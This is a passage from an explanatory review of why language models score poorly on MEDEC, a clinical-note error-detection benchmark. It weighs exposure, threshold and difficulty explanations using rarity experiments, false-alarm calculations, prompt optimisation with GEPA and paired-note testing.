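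Exams may also exaggerate what models can do. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that models are much better at picking the right option in a multiple-choice question than at judging whether a single proposed answer is correct. Judging was almost as hard for them as producing the answer. A model could therefore do well on a medical exam and badly at checking clinical notes for errors, even if its training text had plenty of both exams and notes.

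Verifying a simple fact seems to be easier than producing it. All the models that Davidson and colleagues trained learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. GPT-5.4 could give the final score of only half the basketball games from around 2013, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Checking a clinical note is different because nobody tells the checker which statement to doubt. Difficulty is also not independent of exposure, since Davidson and colleagues' models could neither produce nor verify a fact when they had very little training text. A harder skill may just need more examples.

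Clinical notes are particularly difficult, according to Zhang and Beheshti, because a checker must distinguish wrong decisions from unconventional but appropriate ones. An unusual drug might be a mistake, or the doctor might have had a good reason that isn't in the note. Doctors find this hard too. The two who took the MEDEC test agreed on which sentence was wrong, if any, in only 57.9% of the notes they both read.

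Errors in the answer key would also lower everyone's scores. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a similar test in three languages, *MedErrBench*, and drew its English part mostly from the same exam collection as the MS texts. They found wrong labels on 7.5% of the English test items, but about 60% of these labels mixed up management and treatment errors, which doesn't affect whether a note contains an error. About 12% of the Arabic items had problems, including outdated procedures, which are more serious. If MEDEC has similar faults, they could account for a few points of the shortfall, but hardly all of it.

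### How the explanations can combine

All three explanations could be true at once. Models might raise false alarms *because* hospital notes are unfamiliar. A model trained mostly on edited prose will assign a low probability to shorthand like "Imp gout. Colch". If it treats improbable text as an error, it will flag correct notes for their style.

Several studies of models as graders suggest that this confusion is real:

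- *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 model underrated improbable sentences compared with human graders.
- In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-4 favoured predictable summaries more than experts did. It even tended to give lower marks when the article being summarised was hard to predict, which is no fault of the summary.
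- *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) attributes models' preference for their own writing to its predictability.
- In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated preference for answers from related models by 61%, though predictable answers may also have been better.

But *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) found only weak preferences when two small model families compared short stories. One family slightly preferred the more predictable story, and the other, if anything, preferred the less predictable one. None of these studies used clinical notes, so the link to false alarms on them is still a guess.

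If the guess is right, it complicates the tests. Suppose that unfamiliar style adds an amount u to the suspicion score of every note, correct or not. Then

sensitivity = Φ(d + u − t) and specificity = Φ(t − u).

Raising u has the same effect as lowering t. A model with a sensible threshold of 0.68 and u = 0.98 would have the same sensitivity and specificity as o1-preview, so we can't tell from these rates whether the prompt or the unfamiliar prose is responsible. A stricter prompt could also compensate for either. If better instructions removed most false alarms, that would show that the models had the ability, but not that they had been trained on enough hospital notes.

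Lack of exposure could also reduce d, for instance if a model doesn't understand the shorthand at all, and no change of threshold can fix that.

### What each explanation predicts

Adding clinical text to training is the most direct way to test whether lack of exposure explains the shortfall. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) notes that models trained on clinical notes learn treatment practices and documentation patterns that general collections lack. But if models lack examples of error checking rather than clinical prose, ordinary notes won't help much, and developers would need notes with errors marked and corrected.

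Testing a model on paired notes can separate ability from bias. The two notes in a pair differ in one sentence, which is wrong in only one of them. The model judges each note separately, and Zhang and Beheshti count a pair as correct only if the model flags the note with the error and clears the other. This both-correct rate cannot exceed the lower of sensitivity and specificity on the same notes. A model that clears 38% of correct notes can therefore get at most 38% of pairs right, however large its d.

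A low both-correct rate is thus compatible with all three explanations. A more informative test is to use a stricter prompt on the pairs in which the model flagged both notes. If the model then clears only the correct note, it could already tell the two apart, but if it clears both, it probably couldn't.

The table gives the predictions of each explanation if it were the whole story.

| Test | Exposure | Threshold | Difficulty |
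|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt changes | Small gains, unless the prompt supplies the missing examples or offsets unfamiliar style | Large gains: far fewer false alarms and few extra misses | Fewer false alarms but about as many extra misses |
| Developers add clinical text to training | Clear gains, largest on hospital notes | Little change under the same prompt | Small gains at best |
| Doctors take the same test | Doctors do much better, especially on hospital notes | Doctors raise fewer false alarms but don't find many more errors | Doctors also make many mistakes and often disagree |
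| Models judge notes in pairs | Low both-correct rate, lowest on hospital notes | Many pairs with both notes flagged, which a stricter prompt puts right | Low both-correct rate under any prompt; a stricter one leads models to clear both notes |

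## Whether rarity lowers performance when difficulty is equal

The exposure explanation assumes that models do worse on tasks that were rare in their training text. This is hard to test on clinical notes because rare tasks are often harder as well. Simple puzzles are more useful because researchers can write two versions that need the same steps, one common online and the other rare, and see whether a model does worse on the rare one.

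### Why common tasks and probable answers should be easier

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicts that language models will do better on common tasks than on rare ones. Neural networks usually get better at a task with more examples of it, and pretraining text contains more examples of common tasks.

They also predicted that models would do worse when the right answer is an improbable piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer. A language model produces a likely continuation of its input, and by Bayes' rule

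P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

Here P(output) is the probability of the answer as a piece of text, whatever the input. When a model decodes a message in a known cipher, only one answer fits, so P(input | output) should be zero for every other answer, and P(output) shouldn't matter. But a trained model only approximates these probabilities, so wrong answers still have a small chance.

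Suppose a message decodes to an odd sentence, and a slightly wrong decoding gives an ordinary one. The model might assign P(input | output) a value of 0.9 for the odd sentence and 0.01 for the ordinary one, which favours the right answer by 90 to 1. But if the ordinary sentence is 1,000 times more probable as English, the wrong answer is about 11 times more probable overall. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' mistakes should look as if they came from this calculation, not that models perform it.

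By the same argument, an improbable *input* should do less harm than an improbable answer, because it matters only when the model needs experience with that particular text. An improbable answer matters whenever the model is unsure.

### Matched tests on GPT-4

In a shift cipher, the writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "gout" becomes "tbhg", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "sagf". The reader decodes either one by moving each letter back the same number of places. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, so that shift is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12.

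McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same sentence in both ciphers. With a shift of 13, it correctly returned "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, it returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English but shares little with the original message beyond its first letter.

They then tested all 25 possible shifts on 100 sentences from a news site. The prompt always gave the size of the shift and one worked example. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, but less than 3% with any other shift. For example, it decoded 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in C4, a large public collection of web text.

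Difficulty can hardly explain this, since a person who can count back one place or three can also count back two. A shift of 13 has one small advantage, because moving 13 places forwards or backwards gives the same letter, so a model can't get the direction wrong. But GPT-4 did even better on shifts of 1 and 3, which don't have this advantage. Those better results are a slight problem for the argument from frequency, because 13 is by far the most common shift in C4. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mix of documents from C4.

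Their other pairs of tasks gave similar results:

| Common version | Rare version | GPT-4, common | GPT-4, rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate into Pig Latin | Translate into an invented variant ending in "uv" | 39% | 13% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | Join the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort words in reverse | 80% | 32% |

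The arithmetic result has another possible explanation. Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so GPT-4 may have memorized some of the answers from conversion tables without being any better at the arithmetic.

Number sorting serves as a control for the alphabetical sorting result. In C4, mentions of alphabetical order are about 150 times as common as mentions of reverse alphabetical order, but ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so sorting backwards is not difficult in itself.

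Pig Latin allows a finer comparison because its versions are nearly identical. In each, the speaker moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds "ay", so "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". The versions differ by only a letter or so, in the minority of words that begin with a vowel. For example, "in" can become "inway", "inay", "inyay" or "inhay". McCoy and colleagues found 68, 46, 26 and 8 examples of these endings, respectively, in the Pile, a public training collection. GPT-4's accuracy was 42% with the most common version and as low as 23% with the rarer ones.

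When GPT-4 translated back into English, its performance did not differ significantly between versions. McCoy and colleagues think that removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one. If the same is true in medicine, a lack of examples should harm a model's ability to write corrections more than its ability to flag errors. The school mathematics experiments by Ye and colleagues also suggested this pattern.

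To test the effect of the answer alone, McCoy and colleagues kept the cipher fixed at a shift of 13 and varied the hidden sentences. One set came from the news site. In a second set, software had replaced some words with less likely ones, and in a third it had also shuffled the words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. It reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it wasn't. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives another example, in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

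The probability of the input mattered less, as predicted. GPT-4 encoded probable sentences in the cipher with 21% accuracy and improbable ones with 11%. GPT-3.5's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two.

In all these tests, McCoy and colleagues asked for an answer directly, without encouraging the model to write out its working, because they were comparing two conditions rather than seeking the best possible score. They argue that rare tasks are harder for language models, not impossible. They also left post-training out of their analysis, reasoning that pretraining lasts much longer and probably has more influence. This was reasonable in 2023, but post-training has since become much more important.

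### The same tests on o1-preview

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of the first study's tests on OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview. On five pairs of tasks, the model did about equally well on the common and rare versions. It formed acronyms correctly from first letters 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9% of the time. GPT-4 had scored 3% with second letters.

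With scores so close to 100%, there was little room for a difference to appear, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. They gave o1-preview lists in which every word began with the letter "i", so that it had to compare later letters. It now did substantially better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. They also compared shifts of 13 and 12 on sentences of varying probability. Accuracy was about the same for both shifts on ordinary sentences, but higher with a shift of 13 on improbable ones.

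The probability of the answer still had a large effect. In the cipher task, accuracy rose from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. o1-preview also wrote much longer working for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than for the common versions, even though it was equally accurate on both. For the other three pairs of tasks, the working was about the same length.

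Training in reasoning apparently removed most of the penalty for rarity on easy tasks, but less of it on hard ones. The same model, o1-preview, was 15 points less accurate at flagging errors in MEDEC's hospital notes than in its exam texts. It was far from perfect on both, so rarity could still have an effect on this task.

But the comparison is not very close. The UW subset contains a rarer kind of input text, but the task is no rarer. In the puzzles, improbable inputs lowered performance less than rare tasks or improbable answers did. Hospital shorthand may be an exception, since a model can hardly learn what "AVSS" means except from text that uses it.

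### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested the same idea by changing one rule of a familiar task. For example, in base 10, the usual system, 27 + 35 = 62. In base 9, which has no digit 9, a column carries when it reaches nine, so 27 + 35 = 63. A model that has learned the general method of addition should be able to add in either base.

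They designed eleven tasks and gave them to four models. GPT-4 was the strongest, and these are some of its results when the prompt asked it to think step by step:

| Task | Usual rule | Accuracy | Changed rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 10 | 98.2% | Base 9 | 38.6% |
| Work out what a program does | Lists start at position 0 | 73.5% | Lists start at position 1 | 24.8% |
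| Decide whether a chess opening is legal | Normal starting positions | 87.8% | Knights and bishops swapped | 53.6% |
| Decide whether a conclusion follows | Premises fit common sense | 98.8% | Premises contradict it | 82.7% |

Guessing would score 50% on the chess task, so GPT-4 did little better than chance with the pieces swapped. Wu and colleagues checked whether it had understood the new rules by asking easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9 or where the bishops now stand. GPT-4 answered at least 90% of these correctly for the four tasks in the table.

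Difficulty is harder to rule out. As Wu and colleagues point out, sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and a musician playing a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual one and then transpose it. But these differences seem too small to account for a fall from 98% to 39%. The results for other bases also suggest that frequency matters. GPT-4 scored higher in bases 8 (60.2%) and 16 (74.0%), which programmers often use, than in bases 9 (38.6%) and 11 (56.5%), which are closer to 10.

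GPT-4 did more than repeat memorized text, though. It scored well above zero in every number base, and models that did better on the usual tasks mostly did better on the changed ones too.

Adding 16 worked sums to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%, which closed most of the gap. In MEDEC, ten similar examples raised GPT-4.1's accuracy at flagging errors by less than five points. If models struggled mainly because they had rarely seen error checking, one might expect examples to help more. But the gain may have been smaller because a corrected note about gout doesn't explain how to check a note about heart failure, whereas a worked sum shows a method that applies to every other sum.

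### Repeats with newer models

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, ran the cipher test on several later models, with both English words and random nonsense words. Most of the models failed almost completely. GPT-4o was the exception, and still did much better with Caesar's shift of 3:

| Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 82% | 40% | 34% |
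| Nonsense words | 16% | 20% | 18% |

The advantage of the common shift disappeared with nonsense words. Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised how particular English words look when encoded with that shift. If they are right, part of a model's apparent skill at a common task is recall of memorised answers to common items.

GPT-4o also wrote code to solve the cipher, and every program worked for every shift. So it could produce a correct general method and still give wrong answers when it applied the method itself. Including fifty examples in the prompt made almost no difference. This weakens the argument from MEDEC's examples above, because examples can fail to help even on a task where rarity clearly matters.

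The reasoning model QwQ-32B, from Alibaba, often decoded nonsense words correctly, but then treated the result as a possible mistake because it wasn't English, and ran out of space before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, also treated its result as a possible mistake on the one message it received, but eventually gave the right answer. A model could similarly flag a correct clinical note as wrong because it describes an unusual patient.

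Familiar facts can also override an instruction. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models, with about 3 and 7 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). When the questions included premises that contradicted familiar facts, the larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% and the smaller one's from 64.2% to 36.0%. A model that relies on familiar facts when checking clinical notes will notice a wrong diagnosis, but it may also "correct" a detail that is true of the patient but not of most others.

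*FreqBLiMP* (2026) applies the idea to grammar by putting rarer words into sentences while keeping their structure the same. It compares two ways of testing a model, one using the probabilities the model gives to sentences and the other asking it for a yes-or-no judgement. Rarer words lowered both scores for some constructions, including one kind of passive sentence, where each fell by about 15 points. But for a construction with "there" as the subject, the probability score rose slightly, from 86.0% to 88.6%, while yes-or-no accuracy fell from 88.5% to 76.1%.

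In that last case the models had apparently kept the grammatical knowledge, but unfamiliar words made them worse at giving a verdict. So lower accuracy on rare material doesn't always mean that a model lacks the relevant ability. Models tested on MEDEC also have to give verdicts, so unfamiliar hospital terms might lower their scores in the same way. But the results vary a lot between grammatical constructions, and grammar is a much narrower subject than medicine.

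### Tracing scores back to the training text

Another approach is to count how often relevant text occurs in pretraining data and compare the counts with a model's scores. Wu and colleagues cite an early example, a 2022 study by Razeghi and colleagues, who found that models did arithmetic better with numbers that appeared more often in their training text.

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, extended this to translation, trivia questions, exam questions on many subjects, and school mathematics. They used Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, so they could search the actual training text. For each task, they collected pairs of related phrases, one from a question and one from its answer, and counted the training documents that contained both.

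In models with more than about 410 million parameters, performance on all four tasks generally rose with the number of matching pairs. Wang and colleagues checked that the Pile didn't contain long passages from the test questions, so ordinary contamination is unlikely to explain the rise.

The rise still has two possible explanations, and both would produce the same curve. A model might do better on a question because it has stored the pairing of those phrases, or because it has learned something more general from the larger amount of relevant text, such as how one language relates to another.

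To distinguish between them, Wang and colleagues estimated how strongly the training text links an input phrase x to an answer phrase y:

P(y | x) = documents containing both x and y / documents containing x.

If 1,000 documents mention a disease and 50 of them also mention a certain drug, the estimated probability that a document about the disease mentions the drug is 0.05. The model's ranking of answer phrases was then compared with the ranking given by these estimates. The two rankings should match closely if the model reproduces its training text and differ if it generalises.

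Trivia questions showed the strongest match, with a rank correlation above 0.35 that increased with model size. Translation and school mathematics showed no significant match. More relevant text went with better translation, but larger models produced more translation pairs that appeared nowhere in the training documents, so the improvement probably didn't come from copying. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the mathematics problems, so the researchers scored how closely the working resembled the reference solution, which is a much weaker measure.

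A third possibility is that people write more often about easy things, in which case frequent items would get better scores even if frequency itself had no effect. Wang and colleagues looked for causal evidence by estimating how much training on individual documents had lowered the model's error on the test questions. Relevant documents had the largest estimated influence on trivia and the smallest on translation, which agrees with their other results, but they sampled only 50 documents per question.

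For clinical notes, both memorisation and generalisation would count as effects of exposure, but they require different training text. If checking notes depends on stored pairings, a model needs text about each particular drug and disease, whereas if it depends more on general skill, a model could learn much of that skill from other kinds of text. Finding an error probably takes some of both, since a checker needs medical facts and has to notice where they matter.

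### Learning something rare from something related

The strongest evidence that models can manage without direct examples comes from an experiment on English grammar. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally can't go with a plural. They trained small models on 100 million words, closer to the amount a person encounters than to the amount commercial models train on. The text contained 2,448 of these phrases, in about 0.02% of its utterances.

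To pass a test item, a model had to score the correct phrase above each of four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Guessing would succeed one time in 16, or 6.25%. Models trained on the full text passed about 70% of items. Misra and Mahowald then removed every instance of this construction that they had detected, substituted other text to keep the total amount the same, and trained new models, which still passed 47%.

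Their software might have missed a few of the phrases, so they tested whether those could explain the result. Their conclusions did not change. They also trained models on text in which the phrases had an impossible word order, as in "five beautiful a days". These models scored 37% on the order they had seen, lower than the 47% that other models scored on the real construction without having seen it.

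The models seem to have learned the construction from related ones, such as "a few days is all we need", which treats a plural as a single amount. When Misra and Mahowald also removed phrases like this, unseen examples of the rare construction became 36.5% less likely on average. Removing the same amount of unrelated text had much less effect.

This challenges the exposure explanation's premise that nothing else in training makes up for the missing text. Published case reports, for example, describe many mistaken diagnoses, and they could help models check notes for errors in the way that "a few days" helped with "a beautiful five days". But removing direct examples still lowered the models' scores by 23 points, so related text seems to be only a partial substitute for them, at least in grammar.

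### Unfamiliar puzzles in 2026

Most of the models in these experiments are now old. The clearest recent evidence on unfamiliar tasks comes from puzzles that resemble small video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them as turn-based environments with no instructions. The player must explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a series of actions. The puzzles avoid language and outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, keeps some of the puzzles hidden so that models can't memorise them.

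Every leading model scored below 1% when the test launched in March 2026, as The Decoder reported. That spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly. ARC Prize's published results include 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November.

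The highest scores on ARC-AGI-3 come from an adapted setup that OpenAI's models can use more effectively. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes down. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and software condenses long sessions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the adapted one.

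In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, so these are not brute-force solutions. The model wrote down each game's rules in a compact notation it devised and used this notation to plan several moves ahead.

The best current models can therefore do very well on tasks that are new to them, so it would no longer be reasonable to argue that a model must be bad at checking clinical notes just because its training text contained few examples. But smaller models are still far behind, with Claude Haiku 5.5 scoring 2.82% in October. The hidden games are also new examples of a known type. ARC Prize published 25 of the environments at the launch, and developers may have trained later models on similar games.

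In the puzzles, a player can also try an action and see what happens, so a wrong idea about the rules soon becomes apparent. A model that wrongly flags a prescription in a note gets no such feedback. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The large difference between the two setups is another reason for caution, since a low score may partly reflect how researchers let a model work.

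### From puzzles to clinical notes

The puzzle experiments show that rarity can lower scores when difficulty is about equal, but not how many points it takes off a model's score on MEDEC. GPT-4's scores on two nearly identical ciphers differed by 80 points, while o1-preview scored almost the same on rare and common versions of easy tasks.

A better estimate of rarity's effect would need a task that is common in training text and exactly as hard as error checking, and there isn't an obvious one. Exam questions are easier in some ways, and MEDEC's two subsets differ in more than how familiar their text is.

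The effect of improbable answers may be more relevant than the effect of rare tasks. A model has to write out its correction, and a reasoning model writes a lot of working before it answers. If the model favours probable text in either, it will tend to describe unusual patients as typical ones. The effect applies less directly to flagging an error, which takes only a word or a number.

Claude's answer about the baseball player might be an example. Claude changed the note to say the player had a heart murmur, which made the case more typical but was still wrong. However, changing the diagnosis, as both doctors did, also makes the case more typical, so a preference for probable text doesn't by itself explain why Claude chose the wrong change.

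### Errors in software

Finding mistakes in computer programs is much closer to checking a note than any of these puzzles is. Both tasks involve reading something another person wrote, deciding whether it contains a mistake, and proposing a change. Programmers have also published an enormous number of examples, often as bug reports that describe what went wrong and link to the exact change that fixed it, whereas hospitals hardly ever publish a faulty note beside its correction. Models were already useful for fixing bugs in 2023, when ChatGPT sometimes did it better than the best specialised programs, as Wu and colleagues mention.

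The exposure explanation would predict this, but software also has the advantage that a programmer can test a correction by running the program. Developers can use such tests in post-training to reward correct fixes automatically, and a model with the right tools can test its own answer before giving it. Most notes can't be checked this way. A computer can recalculate a dose, but it can't run a test to find out whether a woman with heartburn should have had an endoscopy.

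If models are better at finding bugs than medical errors, either advantage could be the reason. The two advantages are also hard to separate in principle, because developers can generate as much practice as they can pay for on a task with automatic tests. Even if the internet contained no bug reports, a model could be trained on many bugs in post-training. Experiments that vary a model's pretraining data before reinforcement learning are better suited to separating the two.

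Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 write programs in an invented language identical to Python except that lists start at position 1 instead of 0. Programs in this language are as easy to test as Python programs, but examples of it are much rarer. On the 53 problems for which the change mattered, the share of GPT-4's programs that worked fell from 82.5% in Python to 40.5% in the new language. Rarity can evidently lower performance even when answers are easy to check. But GPT-4 was writing new programs and couldn't run them, so the result doesn't show how well it would have found mistakes in someone else's.

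## Whether models miss the errors or flag too many notes

A model can score badly on MEDEC by missing errors or by flagging correct notes. Too little practice in training could cause either, but better instructions are more likely to reduce false alarms than to help a model notice errors it can't recognise. Ben Abacha and colleagues noticed that o1-preview often reported errors that weren't there. They did not count these false alarms, but readers can calculate the number from their published figures.

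### How many correct notes o1-preview flagged

The error-flagging rates given earlier for o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from a calculation that is not in the MEDEC paper. It starts from the share of errors that each model flagged, which the paper gives for each type of error. Multiplying each share by the number of notes gives whole numbers:

| Type of error | Notes with this error | Flagged by o1-preview | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
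|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 174 | 168 | 104 |
| Next step in management | 168 | 157 | 103 |
| Treatment | 58 | 54 | 35 |
| Choice of drug | 57 | 55 | 40 |
| Organism | 18 | 18 | 15 |
| All | 475 | 452 | 297 |

o1-preview's accuracy of 67.46% means that it judged 624 of the 925 notes correctly. Of these, 452 had an error, so the other 172 were correct notes that it left alone. The test set has 450 correct notes, so o1-preview cleared only 38% of them and raised 278 false alarms. The same arithmetic shows that Claude cleared 352 correct notes (78%) and raised 98 false alarms.

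The doctors read only some of the notes. If those notes had about the same mix of errors as the full test set, the four checkers compare as follows, where d is the measure of ability from the bell-curve model:

| Checker | Sensitivity | Specificity | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 95% | 38% | 1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 78% | 1.1 |
| Doctor 1 | about 81% | about 78% | 1.7 |
| Doctor 2 | about 71% | about 72% | 1.1 |

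o1-preview found more of the errors than either doctor, so its shortfall came entirely from false alarms. Claude's did not. It cleared correct notes about as reliably as Doctor 1, but missed nearly twice as many errors. The threshold explanation therefore fits o1-preview much better than it fits Claude, although both models had nearly the same accuracy.

The calculation can also show what went wrong on the hospital notes. Zhang and Beheshti count 311 texts with errors and 286 correct ones in the MS test set, which leaves 164 of each for the UW test set. o1-preview judged 189 of the 328 UW notes correctly. The paper doesn't say how many of its 23 missed errors were in UW notes, but the two extreme cases set limits:

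| Where the 23 missed errors were | UW errors flagged | Correct UW notes cleared | Correct MS texts cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in UW notes | 141 of 164 (86%) | 48 of 164 (29%) | 124 of 286 (43%) |
| All in MS texts | 164 of 164 (100%) | 25 of 164 (15%) | 147 of 286 (51%) |

In hospital notes, o1-preview caught at least 86% of the errors, but it also wrongly flagged at least 71% of the correct notes, raising at least 116 false alarms. Claude made 82 mistakes on the same notes, counting both missed errors and false alarms.

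o1-preview found fault with most of the hospital notes, whether or not a student had planted an error in them, and it did not overlook many errors in this unfamiliar prose. The drop that Ben Abacha and colleagues cite as evidence for the exposure explanation therefore reflects false alarms more than missed errors.

The published figures don't show whether the model was also worse at telling notes with errors from correct ones in the hospital subset, because they don't show how many of those 23 missed errors were in each subset. If the model missed errors at the same rate in both, d was about 1.6 on the exam texts and only 0.8 on the hospital notes. If 22 of the 23 were in exam texts, d was 1.5 on both, and the model was simply more likely to flag a hospital note, whether or not it contained an error.

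Some of the false alarms may have been real errors, because the hospital notes without a planted error count as correct and the paper doesn't describe any search for mistakes that the hospital staff had made themselves. Such mistakes are common. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared 98 reference notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. A checker without the transcript couldn't notice most of these discrepancies. The staff's own mistakes also can't account for most of o1-preview's false alarms, because both doctors agreed with the answer key on about three quarters of the hospital notes.

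### Letting software rewrite the prompt

If the original prompt causes many of the false alarms, a better prompt should remove them. Myles and colleagues tested this with GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), a program that improves a model's instructions by trial and error without changing the model's weights. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, who introduced the program in *GEPA* (2025), found that it beat a common form of reinforcement learning by 6% on average across six other tasks, with up to 35 times fewer attempts.

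GEPA uses two models, or two copies of one. The first checks the notes, and the second, the reflector, rewrites the first one's prompt. For MEDEC, the procedure was roughly this:

1. The program starts with the original MEDEC prompt as its only candidate.
2. It picks a candidate, and the checking model uses it to judge a small batch of MS training texts.
3. The reflector receives the prompt, the checking model's output and its score. For each text with an error, it also receives the wrong sentence and the correction.
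4. The reflector works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
5. The checking model tries the new prompt on the same batch. If the score improves, the program adds the prompt to its candidates and scores it on the MS validation texts.
6. The program repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has used up its budget. It then returns the candidate with the best average score on the validation texts.

In step 2, the program can pick any prompt that does best on at least one validation text, even if another prompt has a higher average. The more texts a prompt does best on, the more often the program picks it. This way, a good rule about infections, for example, can carry over from an otherwise mediocre prompt to later ones. If the program always built on the prompt with the highest average, it could end up trying only small variations of one idea.

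The reflector never receives the validation texts, and Myles and colleagues used no UW notes for tuning, so the UW test set is a fair test of whether a prompt written for exam texts also works on hospital notes.

The prompt that GPT-5 wrote for itself mostly limits what counts as an error. Under its rules, acceptable variations in practice are not errors, and the model should ignore grammar and minor preferences and focus on mistakes that would change a patient's care. Another rule covers formatting accidents, such as "mm" and "Hg." on separate lines. That rule could help a model that tends to flag untidy text, especially on hospital notes.

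These are the accuracies before and after, with GPT-5's results first:

| Model | MS, original | MS, rewritten | UW, original | UW, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.0% | 81.6% | 57.6% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.2% | 70.0% | 53.4% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63.5% | 67.3% | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 61.5% | 53.7% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2% | 64.2% | 53.0% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.8% | 52.1% | 52.2% | 50.3% |
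| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.1% | 52.1% | 51.8% | 50.0% |

GPT-5 gained about ten points on exam texts and fifteen on hospital notes. It matched the better doctor on the exam texts and scored three to four points below both doctors on the hospital notes, a gap that could be due to chance.

Most of the improvement seems to come from fewer false alarms. With the original prompt, Qwen3-32B flagged 76.2% of the correct MS texts. Myles and colleagues report that with the new prompts, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5 cleared many more correct texts and missed only slightly more errors. This is what the threshold explanation predicts.

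The improvement more likely came from the prompt's general rules about what not to flag than from its medical hints, such as one about telling chlamydia from a yeast infection. The prompt has only three such hints, all taken from exam-style cases, and most models improved more on the hospital notes. The hints might still have helped GPT-5 with a few notes.

The two smallest models gained nothing from a better threshold and stayed close to chance, because they could hardly tell notes with errors from notes without them.

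After all this, GPT-5 was still 8.7 points less accurate on the hospital notes than on the exam texts. That gap is about three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. GPT-5 may be less able to find errors in hospital notes, as the exposure explanation predicts. The threshold may also still have been wrong for hospital notes, because GEPA tuned the prompt on exam texts. Or the gap may exist because the subsets contain different kinds of errors.

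The smaller models' results make exposure less convincing as a general explanation of the gap. With new prompts, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B did slightly better on hospital notes than on exam texts, even though they had presumably trained on no more hospital notes than GPT-5 had. However, a small model that knows less medicine could do relatively well on the hospital notes simply because their errors contradict other parts of the note.

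### Judging notes in pairs

Zhang and Beheshti reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in August 2026. They tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 3 to 70 billion parameters. Hospitals can run such models on their own computers, so patient records never leave the building.

They used the MS test texts and three similar sets in English, Chinese and Japanese. MEDEC doesn't show which texts describe the same patient, so they paired texts that shared most of their words, which gave 286 pairs. Their main measure was the both-correct rate, the share of pairs in which a model judges both notes correctly.

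A model that guesses at random on each note gets both notes in a pair right 25% of the time (1/2 × 1/2). Thirteen of the 15 models scored below that on average. The best, Qwen3-32B, reached 28.0%. On the MS texts alone, no open-weight model reached 25%.

A score below 25% sounds worse than guessing, but it doesn't have to be. A model that flagged nine notes in ten at random would get only 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of pairs right. The two notes in a pair are also nearly identical, so a model will often give them the same verdict. To see whether a model has any ability at all, it helps to subtract the pairs in which it got both notes wrong:

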